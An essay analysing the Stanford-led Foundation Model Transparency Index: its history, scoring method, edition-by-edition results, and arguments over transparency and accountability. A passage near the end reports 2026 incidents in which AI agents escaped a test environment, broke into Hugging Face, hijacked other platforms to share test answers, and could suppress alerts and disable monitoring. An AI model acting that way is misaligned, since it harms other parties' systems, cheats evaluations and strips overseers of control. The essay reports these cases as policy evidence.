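# Why Stanford Researchers Built the Foundation Model Transparency Index

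## How the index came to be built

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they tell the public about how they build their main models, what those models can do and how people use them. It consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. Eight researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton published the first edition in October 2023, which scored ten companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta.

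Foundation models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, are large AI models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Most of the companies and research groups that develop them have several, so the researchers judged each developer in the index by a single flagship model, the one they considered most prominent or most capable.

In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) use "transparency" to mean the information that developers share about their practices and models. Other AI researchers use the word for the ability to explain why a model produced a particular output, which the index does not measure. A developer that published the sources of its training data and the size of its model would gain points even if nobody could explain any of the model's answers. Points also depend on disclosure rather than good conduct,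 so a developer that discloses very low wages for the people who label its data earns the point for wages, while one that pays well but doesn't disclose it does not.

The points add up to what social scientists call a composite index, a single score that combines many simpler measurements of something complex. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by living standards, is a familiar example.

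The 100 indicators are divided according to the stages of a foundation model's supply chain. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) traces one such chain, that of the image generator Stable Diffusion. People take photographs, which they or others put on the web. The organization LAION filters a large scrape of the web into a dataset, LAION-5B. Researchers at two German universities and the company Runway train Stable Diffusion on part of that dataset, using 256 specialized chips. The company Stability AI then replaces one component of the model and offers the resulting variant to the public as an image-editing tool.

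The index divides its 100 indicators into three groups. The 32 upstream indicators cover the data, human labor, computing hardware and energy that go into the model. Another 33 cover the model itself, such as its size, capabilities and risks, and the tests its developer has run. The remaining 35, called downstream indicators, cover distribution and use, such as what the developer forbids users to do, how many people the model affects and how someone it harms can seek redress.

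### The Stanford center and its earlier projects

The index came out of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which opened in August 2021 within the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), with computer scientist Percy Liang as director. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021), the center brought together more than 175 researchers from over ten departments. In that announcement, Stanford HAI was already complaining that industry held most of the engineering skill and computing power needed to train these models, and often did not release the data and code that outsiders would need to reproduce the training.

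The center also coined the term "foundation model." *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a 200-page report by more than 100 Stanford scholars, defined it as any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Training generally uses self-supervision, in which the task comes from the data itself, such as predicting a hidden word in a sentence. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues rejected "language model" as too narrow, since some of these models handle images or proteins, and "general-purpose model" because it did not convey how unfinished the models are before adaptation.

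Two observations in that report point towards the later index. Almost all leading language systems of the time were adapted from a handful of models, so a flaw in one model could pass into everything built on it. The public learned about these models mostly from research papers and demonstrations, but the models affected people through deployment, where companies followed their own private rules and often used private data.

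Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, objected to the new term "foundation model", telling Emerging Tech Brew (2021) that it was "an attempt at erasure". Her argument was that these systems were already called large language models, and that anyone who searched for the new name would miss the earlier criticism, including the episode in which Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google after criticizing such models. The index does a little to answer this objection by citing work by Gebru and colleagues on documenting datasets as a basis for six of its ten indicators on training data.

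The center's next step was to test models itself. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), known as HELM, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues tested language models on a common set of evaluations. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) lists the measures: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. HELM presented such testing as a way to provide transparency that language models lacked. Testing can provide only some of it, because it shows how a model behaves but not who labelled the training data or how many people use the product. The researchers also depended on the companies, whom they thanked for the access, support or credits that the tests required.

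*Ecosystem Graphs* followed in March 2023 and covered information that testing cannot reveal. Bommasani and colleagues mapped datasets, models and applications as nodes, linking two nodes when one was necessary to build the other. By 16 March, the map had 262 nodes from 63 organizations and 356 links. Each node had a card with basic facts, construction details (such as training time and emissions) and details of downstream use (such as license, prohibited uses and ways to report a problem). This grouping is close to the one later used in the index.

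The way those cards recorded missing information mattered most for the later index. Annotators entered "unknown" when they could not find a fact that must exist, such as the hardware behind a model. They entered "none" when they searched for something that might not exist, such as a channel for complaints, and found nothing. *Ecosystem Graphs* observed that many "unknown" entries across the map would indicate pervasive opacity. It used the term "dark matter" for things that must exist but about which the public knows essentially nothing, such as GPT-4's training data. Counting the gaps for each developer was a small further step, although *Ecosystem Graphs* did not rank developers.

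The researchers also gave a practical reason for the mapping, based on a comparison with the car industry. When a batch of brakes is faulty, the US road safety agency can have every car with those brakes recalled, and when several cars fail in the same way, investigators can trace the failures to a shared part. Foundation models had no equivalent. If someone showed that an attacker had tampered with LAION-5B, nobody had a reliable way to alert the developers of Stable Diffusion, the companies building on it and their users.

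Separately, in June 2023, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *Generative AI Companies Must Publish Transparency Reports* with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They pointed out that nobody outside the companies knew, for example, how many people had used chatbots to diagnose themselves or how often the answers were wrong. Social media companies already published regular reports on harmful content, and Narayanan and Kapoor wanted AI companies to do the same. For each category of harmful output, a company would define the category, explain how it detects such output, report how often it occurred, describe how it enforced its rules when users broke them, and analyze how well its safeguards worked.

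They expected companies to object to the cost, but argued that estimating frequencies requires only a small sample of conversations, and that software can sort much of it. Human experts would still have to judge some questions, such as whether a piece of legal advice was wrong. They conceded a larger gap for open models, because people can run these on their own machines, where nobody can count how they are used. They would place the duty for open models on the cloud services that host them.

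This added an emphasis on use to the Stanford work. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that the European Union's draft AI law had about a dozen transparency measures for foundation models and that none of them concerned usage. The two groups already knew each other. Narayanan and Kapoor thanked Bommasani for comments on the essay, and *Three Ideas for Regulating Generative AI* summarizes a joint submission to a US federal agency in which Narayanan, Kapoor, Bommasani, Liang and Daniel Zhang asked for supply-chain tracking and public evaluations. Kapoor later joined the index team. Narayanan later wrote *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) with most of that team, proposing company reports modeled on those of social media companies.

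### The June 2023 study of the draft EU AI Act

The closest forerunner of the index appeared four months before it. On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, then still under negotiation. The next day Bommasani, Kevin Klyman, Zhang and Liang (2023) published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, which assessed ten developers against that version. All four later co-authored the index.

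The researchers found 22 requirements for foundation model developers in the draft and kept the 12 that outsiders could assess from public information. These covered data (three requirements), computing resources (two), the model itself (four) and its deployment (three). The draft did not specify how to judge compliance, so the researchers wrote a scale from 0 to 4 for each requirement, for a maximum total of 48. Bommasani and Klyman each scored every developer independently, and all four authors settled the differences.

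No developer came close to full marks. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic scored below a quarter of the total, that is, fewer than 12 points. Only Hugging Face, with the BLOOM model from its BigScience collaboration, reached three quarters, or 36. Most developers did badly in the same four areas:

- Few disclosed anything about the copyright status of their training data.
- Reporting of energy use and emissions was patchy.
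- Many listed risks, but relatively few described what they had done about them, and none explained which risks they had left unmitigated and why, as the draft required.
- They rarely published tests of how people might misuse a model or of how robust it was.

Scores also differed between open and closed developers. Open developers let anyone download a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, while closed developers offer access only through a service, if at all. Open developers generally scored well on data and computing resources, where the nonprofit research group EleutherAI got 19 of 20 points. Closed developers did better on deployment, where Google's PaLM 2 got 11 of 12. The researchers found this unsurprising. A company that sells access to its model may see its training data as a trade secret or a legal liability, and a developer that has released its weights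 can hardly monitor how people use them.

This split weakens one of the study's arguments. To show that compliance was feasible, the researchers combined the better score of OpenAI and Hugging Face on each requirement and got 42 out of 48. But OpenAI is closed and Hugging Face's model was open, and the researchers acknowledge that each type of release makes some disclosures easier and others harder. The combined score shows that some company could meet each requirement, but not that one company could meet nearly all of them. The researchers' more modest estimate, that many developers could reach the high 30s or the 40s with plausible changes, rests on their judgment of what companies could reasonably do.

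The researchers concluded that policymakers should make transparency their first priority, because rigorous science, accountability and effective regulation depend on it. Their reasoning is somewhat circular, because they had selected requirements they could assess from public information, and many of those were duties to disclose. They acknowledged that the ten requirements they left out included a few of the most substantive, and said they could not assess them largely because of a lack of transparency. This supports their conclusion, since a regulator in the same position could not have checked those requirements either.

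Bommasani and colleagues called the study the start of a broader initiative to assess and improve developers' transparency. The index used the study's basic procedure but expanded nearly everything else.

| | June 2023 study | October 2023 index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the criteria | Draft EU AI Act | Research literature and public debate |
| Number of criteria | 12 | 100 |
| Points for each | 0 to 4 | 0 or 1 |
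| Highest possible total | 48 | 100 |
| Developers | 10 | 10 |
| Evidence | Public information | Public information |
| Developers' chance to respond | After publication | Before publication |

When the researchers moved away from the draft law, they changed the content of their list of indicators as well as its length. They thought the draft did not deal adequately with data workers or with a model's effects once it was in use. The index has seven indicators on each. Amazon and Inflection also replaced Aleph Alpha and EleutherAI on the list of developers.

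### Making the 2023 edition

To draw up the indicators, Bommasani and colleagues collected concerns from the scientific literature and from public discussion of AI and earlier digital technologies, especially social media. They turned these into specific questions and discussed them with outside researchers until they settled on the final 100. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and references to work supporting that kind of disclosure.

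They then had to choose whom to score. The UK's competition authority had counted 160 foundation models from more than 50 organizations, but a few developers held most of the market. The team picked ten for their influence, for their variety, and for being established companies that later editions could track:

- OpenAI (GPT-4), Anthropic (Claude 2), Google (PaLM 2), Amazon (Titan Text), Cohere (Command), AI21 Labs (Jurassic-2) and Inflection (Inflection-1), all closed
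- Meta (Llama 2), Hugging Face (BLOOMZ) and Stability AI (Stable Diffusion 2), all open

Hugging Face fits the last criterion awkwardly, because BLOOMZ came out of BigScience, a year-long open collaboration that the company had initiated and led. A more serious gap is that none of the ten companies had its headquarters in East Asia, while seven had theirs in the United States. The team considered some East Asian developers important enough to include, but those developers often published too little for the team to attempt a score. The average for the ten therefore probably overstates the industry's transparency, since it leaves out some of the most secretive developers.

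The researchers based the scores on what developers had made public by 15 September 2023. Two researchers independently judged each of the 1,000 pairs of developer and indicator, and agreed on 85.2 percent of them. Because some agreement happens by chance, the team also reported Cohen's kappa, (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. Their kappa of 0.67 implies a chance agreement of about 55 percent. The researchers resolved the disagreements by discussion.

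Next, the researchers sent each company its scores, with the sources and reasoning, and gave it two business weeks to respond. All ten companies replied, and all but Google and AI21 Labs contested particular scores, an average of 8.75 each. These roughly 70 challenges produced a net gain of ten points, an average of 1.25 for each of the eight companies. According to the researchers, the challenges more often exposed misunderstandings about what an indicator meant, and led them to tighten the definitions. Readers can't check this because the team had promised to keep the correspondence private. The final scores are public, with a source and a justification for each.

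The index came out on 18 October 2023, with a top score of 54 out of 100 and an average of 37.

### The team, its funding and its ties to the companies

Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) credits Bommasani and Liang with assembling the team. According to the paper's contribution statement, Bommasani, then a doctoral student in computer science and the center's society lead, led the project and provided the initial vision. Klyman, a master's student in international policy, co-led it and coordinated nearly every part. Liang advised and helped shape the vision. Kapoor, Shayne Longpre of MIT, and Nestor Maslej and Betty Xiong of Stanford worked on the design, execution, analysis and presentation. Zhang worked on all of these except the analysis.

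The money came partly from Stanford HAI's own Hoffman-Yee grants and partly from the AI2050 program at Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt. In the 2021 report on foundation models, Bommasani and colleagues named Google, Microsoft and the McGovern Foundation as the center's funders as of July 2022. The index paper's conflict-of-interest statement covers each author individually but does not mention the center's funders, although Google was among the companies the index scored.

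Four of the eight authors declared a connection with a developer or model they assessed. Liang had been a postdoctoral researcher at Google in 2011–12. Kapoor had worked at Meta until December 2020. Longpre had been a student researcher at Google in 2022, still contributed to Cohere's nonprofit research arm and had taken part in BigScience. Bommasani was not affiliated with any of the companies but, like Longpre, had co-authored the paper on BLOOM, the model from which BLOOMZ derives. Klyman, Maslej, Xiong and Zhang declared no private-sector ties.

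The connections to BigScience deserve the most attention, because Hugging Face finished second and many of its scores relied on the BLOOM paper as evidence. Liang's current business interest is less direct. He had co-founded Together AI, which releases open models. The index did not score the company, but it found open developers more transparent than closed ones. None of this shows that anyone manipulated a score, and readers can check each one against its published source. The choice of the 100 indicators is harder to check, because it depended on the team's judgment of what matters.

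Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) stated in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that they had finalized all scores before then, that he took no part in the project afterwards, and that Bommasani had independently reviewed his contributions.

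## Was transparency declining?

Bommasani and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2023 paper that "transparency is on the decline" even as foundation models affected society more. They were claiming that developers disclosed less by 2023 than they once had, and that the field was repeating the secrecy of earlier digital technologies, above all social media.

The paper contains little direct evidence of change over time. Its main example is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI said it had trained GPT-4 to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), using public data and data licensed from other companies, and had then adjusted the model using human feedback. It refused to give further details about the model's architecture and size, the hardware, the training compute (the total amount of calculation), how it built the dataset or the training method.

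This was a striking refusal by one of the most influential developers, but one document can't establish a trend. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that "little to no evidence" existed about which developers were transparent about which matters. That lack of evidence is a good reason to build an index, but it is hard to reconcile with a confident statement about the direction of the whole field.

### Successive models from the same developer

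Comparing each company's newer model with its predecessor gives a better test. The table covers three pairs.

| Model | Size | Training data | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion parameters | Amount and sources | Disclosed |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Withheld | "Public" and "licensed" only | Withheld |
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion parameters | Amount, and share of each type of source | Disclosed |
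| PaLM 2 (2023) | Withheld | Types of source only | Withheld |
| LLaMA (February 2023) | Up to 65 billion parameters | Amount, and share of each named source | Disclosed |
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | Up to 70 billion parameters | Amount, but sources not named | Disclosed |

The contrast is sharpest at OpenAI. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave GPT-3's number of parameters, or weights, and listed the architectural settings of GPT-3 and seven smaller versions. It also described the training data, explained how OpenAI had filtered a large crawl of the web, and discussed total compute and energy use. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that GPT-3 was trained on 570 gigabytes of text, compared with 40 for its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI published no such figures for GPT-4.

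OpenAI refused to disclose how it had built GPT-4, but its report on the model includes results from dozens of exams and benchmarks. The report also contains a long system card, which describes the model's risks and OpenAI's safeguards. In the 2023 index, OpenAI was the only company to earn all five points for capabilities, and it tied with Meta for the most points on risks, with four of seven. It earned only two of ten points on data and one of seven on compute.

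Google also disclosed less about its newer model. Its 2022 paper on PaLM gave the model's size, the amount of training data (780 billion tokens), and the share from each type of source, such as web pages, books and computer code. A year later, Google named the types of source for PaLM 2 but not the amount from each. It said that the largest PaLM 2 model was significantly smaller than the largest PaLM model and had used more compute, but did not give the model's size or the amount of compute.

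Meta cut back its disclosures in fewer areas. For LLaMA, it listed seven data sources and each one's share of the training data. For Llama 2, five months later, it gave a total of 2 trillion tokens but described the sources only as publicly available. It still published the models' sizes and the processor hours used to train them. In the index, Meta earned all six points for basic facts about the model and four of seven for compute.

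All three companies disclosed less about their data, and two of them also stopped disclosing model size and compute. Three companies are a small sample, but they were among the most influential developers. The earlier models don't seem to have been fully transparent either, since Stanford HAI complained in 2021 about unreleased data and code.

### Why companies withheld information

OpenAI attributed its silence to competition and the safety implications of large models. It planned to share more technical details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of transparency.

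Bommasani and colleagues answered that such reasons do not negate the enormous risks that the same companies acknowledge, or the value of greater transparency. This reply shows that secrecy has drawbacks, but not that they outweigh its benefits. If publishing a training method would help a malicious group build a dangerous model, that danger is a reason to withhold it. The reply is stronger against secrecy about matters such as the number of users in each country. Publishing that figure seems unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, although a company might still consider it commercially sensitive.

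Some companies gave more specific reasons than others for withholding information from the 2025 edition. Google argued that an exact compute figure, combined with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the data, could help competitors and attackers reconstruct its approach. It also warned that details about training data could help someone tamper with that data. Anthropic repeated one statement about competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the company considered each one separately.

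Wan and colleagues also found that security concerns do not rule out disclosure altogether. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect model weights from theft, and IBM earned every available upstream point. That score is weaker evidence about the largest developers, however, because IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter model at $10 million and so had less to protect than a company spending hundreds of millions on one model.

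### The first measurement

The 2023 index gave numerical scores for transparency, which had previously been judged by impression. The average score was 37, with Meta highest at 54 and Amazon lowest at 12. Hugging Face, OpenAI and Stability AI scored between 47 and 53.

The gap between open and closed developers was widest upstream, where open developers earned 53 percent of the points on average and closed developers earned 9 percent. AI21 Labs, Inflection and Amazon earned none of the 32 upstream points. The downstream averages were much closer, at 49 percent for open developers and 43 percent for closed ones.

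These scores show how much companies disclosed in September 2023, but not whether they had disclosed more before. To find that out, the researchers would have needed to score older models, such as GPT-3 and PaLM, on the same questions.

The choice of questions makes a decline even harder to infer. Many indicators cover matters on which developers had rarely reported, so a company can score poorly on them every year without becoming less transparent. The GPT-3 paper has sections on data, compute and energy, but none on the wages of data workers or the economic sectors using the model. In 2023 no developer disclosed which sectors or people its models affected, or which countries those people lived in, and the average score for impact was 11 percent.

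### The scores in 2024 and 2025

The next edition seemed to contradict the claim of a decline. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) scored 14 developers on the same 100 indicators and found an average of 58, up 21 points in about seven months. They concluded that the recent trend toward less transparency was "more nuanced than is commonly understood," but later in the paper they wrote that transparency had been declining for several years and was unlikely to recover soon.

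Much of the increase came from a change in method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 companies submitted reports and could disclose new information in them. These new disclosures added 14.2 points to the average score, which would otherwise have been about 44. That figure is still not strictly comparable with the 2023 average of 37, because six of the developers were new and companies could point to public documents that a search might miss.

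Three companies kept the same flagship model in both editions, so their scores rose because they disclosed more about it. AI21 Labs rose by 50 points for Jurassic-2, Meta by six for Llama 2 and OpenAI by one for GPT-4. OpenAI gained its point by clarifying that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate. These increases do not show whether the companies would disclose as much about their next models.

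In 2025 the average fell to 41, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) repeated the earlier claim in its title. But the researchers had changed the index again, keeping only nine indicators the same, adapting 36 and adding 55. They also raised some standards. A company could previously earn a point by clearly describing several of its model's capabilities, but now had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have after the initial training.

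The companies in the index had also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined with an average score of about 22. For the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, the average fell from about 55 to 49, a drop of six points, compared with 17 for the overall average. Among those nine, IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72, while the other seven fell. Mistral fell furthest, from 55 to 18, but it had submitted its own report in 2024, whereas in 2025 the researchers had to compile one from public sources.

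Six companies appear in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| **Average** | **36** | **54** | **43** |

All six companies' scores rose in 2024 and fell in 2025, but four still ended above their 2023 scores. The other two, Meta and OpenAI, went from the top of this group to the bottom. AI21 Labs accounts for most of the group's net gain. Without it, the average was 38 in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 38 in 2025. Since the 2025 indicators were partly stricter, an unchanged score may reflect some improvement.

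### What companies stopped disclosing

The totals are hard to compare, so the strongest evidence of decline is information that a company published for one model but not for the next. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that training Jurassic-2 took 6 × 10²³ calculations, used 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and emitted the equivalent of 200 to 300 tons of carbon dioxide. It gave none of these figures for its 2025 flagship, Jamba 1.6, and referred instead to its computing providers' sustainability programs. It also stopped disclosing the size of its training data, which it had previously reported as 1.2 trillion tokens.

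AI21 Labs did become less open about compute, but this reversed only one year of disclosure, since it had earned no points for compute in 2023. Its total score was still 41 points higher than in 2023.

Wan and colleagues found similar declines in disclosure at other companies. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of computing power for GPT-4, but in 2025 it named no provider for o3. It also published less about how it enforced its usage rules. Meta released a technical report for Llama 2 but, as Stanford HAI noted, none for Llama 4. Meta still reported the type of chip, the total processor hours and the emissions from training, but not the number of chips.

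No 2026 edition of the index had appeared by early December 2026, so its latest scores describe companies in 2025. Two narrower sources suggest that companies remained secretive about training. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reported that no developer in a timeline of leading models had published its training compute. Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI, estimates training compute for some models, but its estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30. For almost all the leading models of the previous year, it could not produce even a rough estimate.

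Disclosure of training data was similarly incomplete for open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Mozilla also described a Swiss public consortium that had released a model's weights, data and training code, which shows that fuller disclosure was still possible.

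### How much of the claim holds

There is good evidence that a few leading companies began disclosing less about how they built their models. Between 2020 and 2023, OpenAI and Google stopped publishing the size, data and compute of their main models, and Meta stopped naming its data sources. The index defines transparency more broadly, to include labor, risks, use and social impact, and nobody had a baseline for that from before 2023. The index's scores later rose and then partly fell back, but changes in method account for much of both movements.

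The comparison with social media better supports the claim that AI developers were secretive than the claim that they were becoming more so. Bommasani and colleagues argued that social media companies had disclosed too little about how they moderated content and shared users' data, and that serious harm had followed. But the researchers also acknowledged that those companies had slowly become more open. Facebook, for example, published a library of advertisements and regular reports on how it enforced its rules. Leading AI developers became less open, moving from detailed research papers to guarded product announcements.

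## Does accountability depend on transparency?

Secrecy at AI companies matters only if disclosure would do some good. Bommasani and colleagues make a stronger claim than that. They call transparency "an essential precondition" for public accountability, scientific innovation and effective governance. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A few companies build foundation models, which can affect billions of people who have no say over them.
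2. Outsiders can't see how the companies make the models, and often can't tell when someone is using one.
3. Without that information, outsiders can't identify harm, work out who is responsible or write sound rules.
4. Accountability, science and governance therefore need transparency.

Accountability means being answerable to others who can judge one's conduct and impose consequences. Nobody can judge conduct they know nothing about, so some information has to reach outsiders. It is less clear that the information must come from the people being judged or reach the public, since outsiders sometimes find things out for themselves and a regulator may know what the public does not.

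### Who needs the information

When the index came out, Stanford HAI named four groups that suffer from secrecy, including businesses and academics. Businesses can't tell whether it is safe to build products on a model. They may become liable for behavior they can't explain, and a developer can alter or withdraw the model their product depends on. Academics struggle to use commercial models in research. For example, if a model does well on an exam, a researcher who knows nothing about the training data can't tell whether it included the questions.

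Policymakers face disputes over copyright, labor, energy use and bias. Bommasani told Stanford HAI that without transparency regulators "can't even pose the right questions". In *Looking Beyond the Black Box* (Iyer, 2023), Klyman similarly said that to write better rules, policymakers need to know more about how these systems work. Without transparency, consumers also can't learn a model's limits or seek redress for harm. In 2023, none of the ten developers offered users a way to seek redress.

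These groups don't all need public disclosure. A large business customer can ask a developer for information privately before signing a contract. Bommasani and colleagues want such customers to also negotiate contracts that require developers to publish information relevant to the wider public. Consumers can't negotiate like this. Someone who is refused a bank loan may not even know that the bank used a model. Few consumers would read a technical report, so they depend on journalists, researchers and campaigners to read it for them, and those people need public information.

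### Lessons from earlier technologies

Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies tend to hide how they develop and run new digital products, and that this secrecy eventually leads to harm. Some of their examples fit this pattern better than others.

In Myanmar, people used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, before and during the army's campaign of killings and expulsions in 2017. Bommasani and colleagues write that Facebook's secrecy about content moderation contributed to the massacres. The secrecy was probably a minor cause. Facebook had too few moderators who could read Burmese, and publishing the number might have brought pressure sooner. But local activists had been warning the company for years, and it did too little in response.

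Secrecy was more central to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The political consultancy obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a quiz app, which collected details about the friends of people who took the quiz. Those friends couldn't object to the transfer because they didn't know about it. Facebook learned of it in 2015 but did not tell the users until 2018, after a whistleblower had gone to the press. But Facebook had openly offered app developers access to data about users' friends, so the practice behind the scandal was already known within the industry.

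The other two examples are about outside research. Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton used automated browsers to visit a million websites and record which companies were tracking visitors. Bommasani and colleagues credit the project with raising public awareness, ending some practices that infringed privacy and leading to new privacy tools. The researchers didn't need the trackers' cooperation, because tracking code runs in the visitor's browser, where anyone with the right software can observe it. Nobody can study an AI company's training data, wages or energy use this way, because none of these passes through the user's computer.

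Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark studied Uber drivers in 2016 through interviews and online forum posts. They found that Uber controlled its drivers partly by withholding information, such as a ride's destination until the driver had accepted it. The secrecy was part of the harm, and outsiders documented it by talking to the people affected. Bommasani and colleagues don't report any remedy for the drivers, although they say that research on hidden labor, such as the work people do through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, drew lawmakers' attention.

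None of these remedies began with a company volunteering information. The examples show more strongly that outsiders must find out what companies are doing than that companies must publish it. They also show the harm in waiting for a leak. Bommasani and colleagues argue that journalists eventually expose practices that cause systemic harm, but that the harm often grows while the practices stay hidden.

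### Necessary but not sufficient

Bommasani and colleagues claim only that transparency is necessary. They acknowledge that a company could reveal its emissions or its treatment of workers and then change nothing.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) criticizes transparency as an ideal for holding algorithms to account. Bommasani and colleagues cite it for the observation that organizations often keep their bad practices unless a public movement or a government puts pressure on them. Disclosure may reveal a company's conduct, but someone still has to understand it, object to it and have the power to penalize the company.

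In 2021, the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute argued that large technology companies use transparency as "an obfuscation and redirection" from questions about their power and policies. If she is right, disclosure can weaken accountability, because a company that publishes a lot looks responsible and attracts less scrutiny.

Bommasani and colleagues accept that this transparency-washing happens. They warn that companies may use disclosure to avoid comprehensive regulation, and that some interest groups promote it as a "light-touch" alternative to rules that would change business practices. But they also suggest that, for many of their indicators, requiring transparency may be better than imposing stricter rules, because the industry was young in 2023 and stricter rules might hurt small and open developers most. That is a reasonable argument for starting with disclosure, but it weakens as the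 industry matures, and a company hoping to avoid stricter rules could make it indefinitely.

### Accountability without publication

Companies can give regulators information in confidence. Bommasani and colleagues support this where publication would be too risky. They also suggest that independent auditors could examine trade secrets under non-disclosure agreements, provided the developer doesn't choose the auditor. This narrows their claim considerably, since accountability then requires only that some capable outsider has the information.

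They reply that audits are not always a good substitute for publication, and that companies cite competition to justify secrecy even about widespread practices whose disclosure would not harm them. Confidentiality also makes it harder for the public to judge the regulator. If a regulator receives an alarming report and does nothing, nobody else may find out.

Outsiders can also discover harm without the developer's help, as the AI hacking incidents of 2026 showed. OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting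 by MIT Technology Review, adds that outside researchers discovered two earlier incidents from May, in which OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems to share test answers. OpenAI disclosed neither incident until the researchers had found them.

These incidents count partly against the argument that transparency is a precondition for accountability, because victims and researchers uncovered harm that the developer had not disclosed. But they could find it only because the agents had reached other people's systems. If the agents had misbehaved entirely inside OpenAI's network, outsiders would probably not have noticed.

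The Hugging Face attack also shows a limit of disclosure that the index can't address. Bommasani and colleagues recommend transparency partly because it takes few resources when a company already has the information. If OpenAI didn't know that its agents had escaped, a duty to disclose could not have produced an earlier warning. That would have required a duty to monitor the agents properly.

Laws can impose substantive duties on a company whether or not it publishes anything. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, made Epic Games pay $245 million for deceptive designs that led players into unwanted purchases. California's case against OpenAI rests on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes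 after the Hugging Face hack*.

Even this route depends on information, and in this case some of it came from OpenAI. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, pointed to the company's October report that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also contrasted OpenAI's public assurances of strict control with what had happened. The court has yet to rule on his allegations, but the suit shows how published statements help an authority build a case. An authority can also use legal powers to demand the facts it needs to prove that a company broke a duty.

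### Privacy, trade secrets and the risk of going first

Some kinds of transparency would harm people whom accountability is supposed to protect, but only a few of the index's indicators conflict with privacy in this way. Two of the 32 upstream indicators measure whether outsiders can search or obtain the training data, which may include names, addresses and private messages. Another measures only whether the developer discloses that the data contains personal information, which the developer can do without exposing anyone. Similarly, a company can publish the number of users in each country without releasing their conversations.

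Disclosure meant for accountability can also expose trade secrets, because a rival can use a published training method whatever the reason for publishing it. Bommasani told Stanford HAI that the team had designed most indicators to avoid conflict with competitive interests. The companies evidently disagree, since they often cited competition when they withheld information in 2025. Auditors and regulators could check some of these claims in confidence.

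Competition also creates a collective action problem. Suppose one developer publishes careful tests showing that its model sometimes gives dangerous advice, while a rival publishes nothing. Investors and regulators can see only the first company's problem, so they may penalize it even if the rival's model is worse. Each company then has a reason to withhold its results, although all of them might be willing to disclose if the others did. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a legal mandate can solve this, because a company loses much less by revealing its risks when its competitors must do the same.

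OpenAI's response to the lawsuit gives the argument some support. Its spokesperson complained that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and cited the company's detailed reports since the attack. But OpenAI is a poor example of a company suffering for its openness, since outsiders had to uncover the two incidents in May.

A mandate also works only if companies lose more by withholding information than by disclosing it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares two laws that require information about training data. California can seek up to $2,500 per violation of AB 2013, while companies that breach the EU AI Act's transparency provisions risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. A large developer could easily pay the California penalty for a single violation. Bommasani and colleagues caution,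 however, that broad disclosure rules could do substantial harm if they ignored differences in companies' resources and business models.

### California's SB 53

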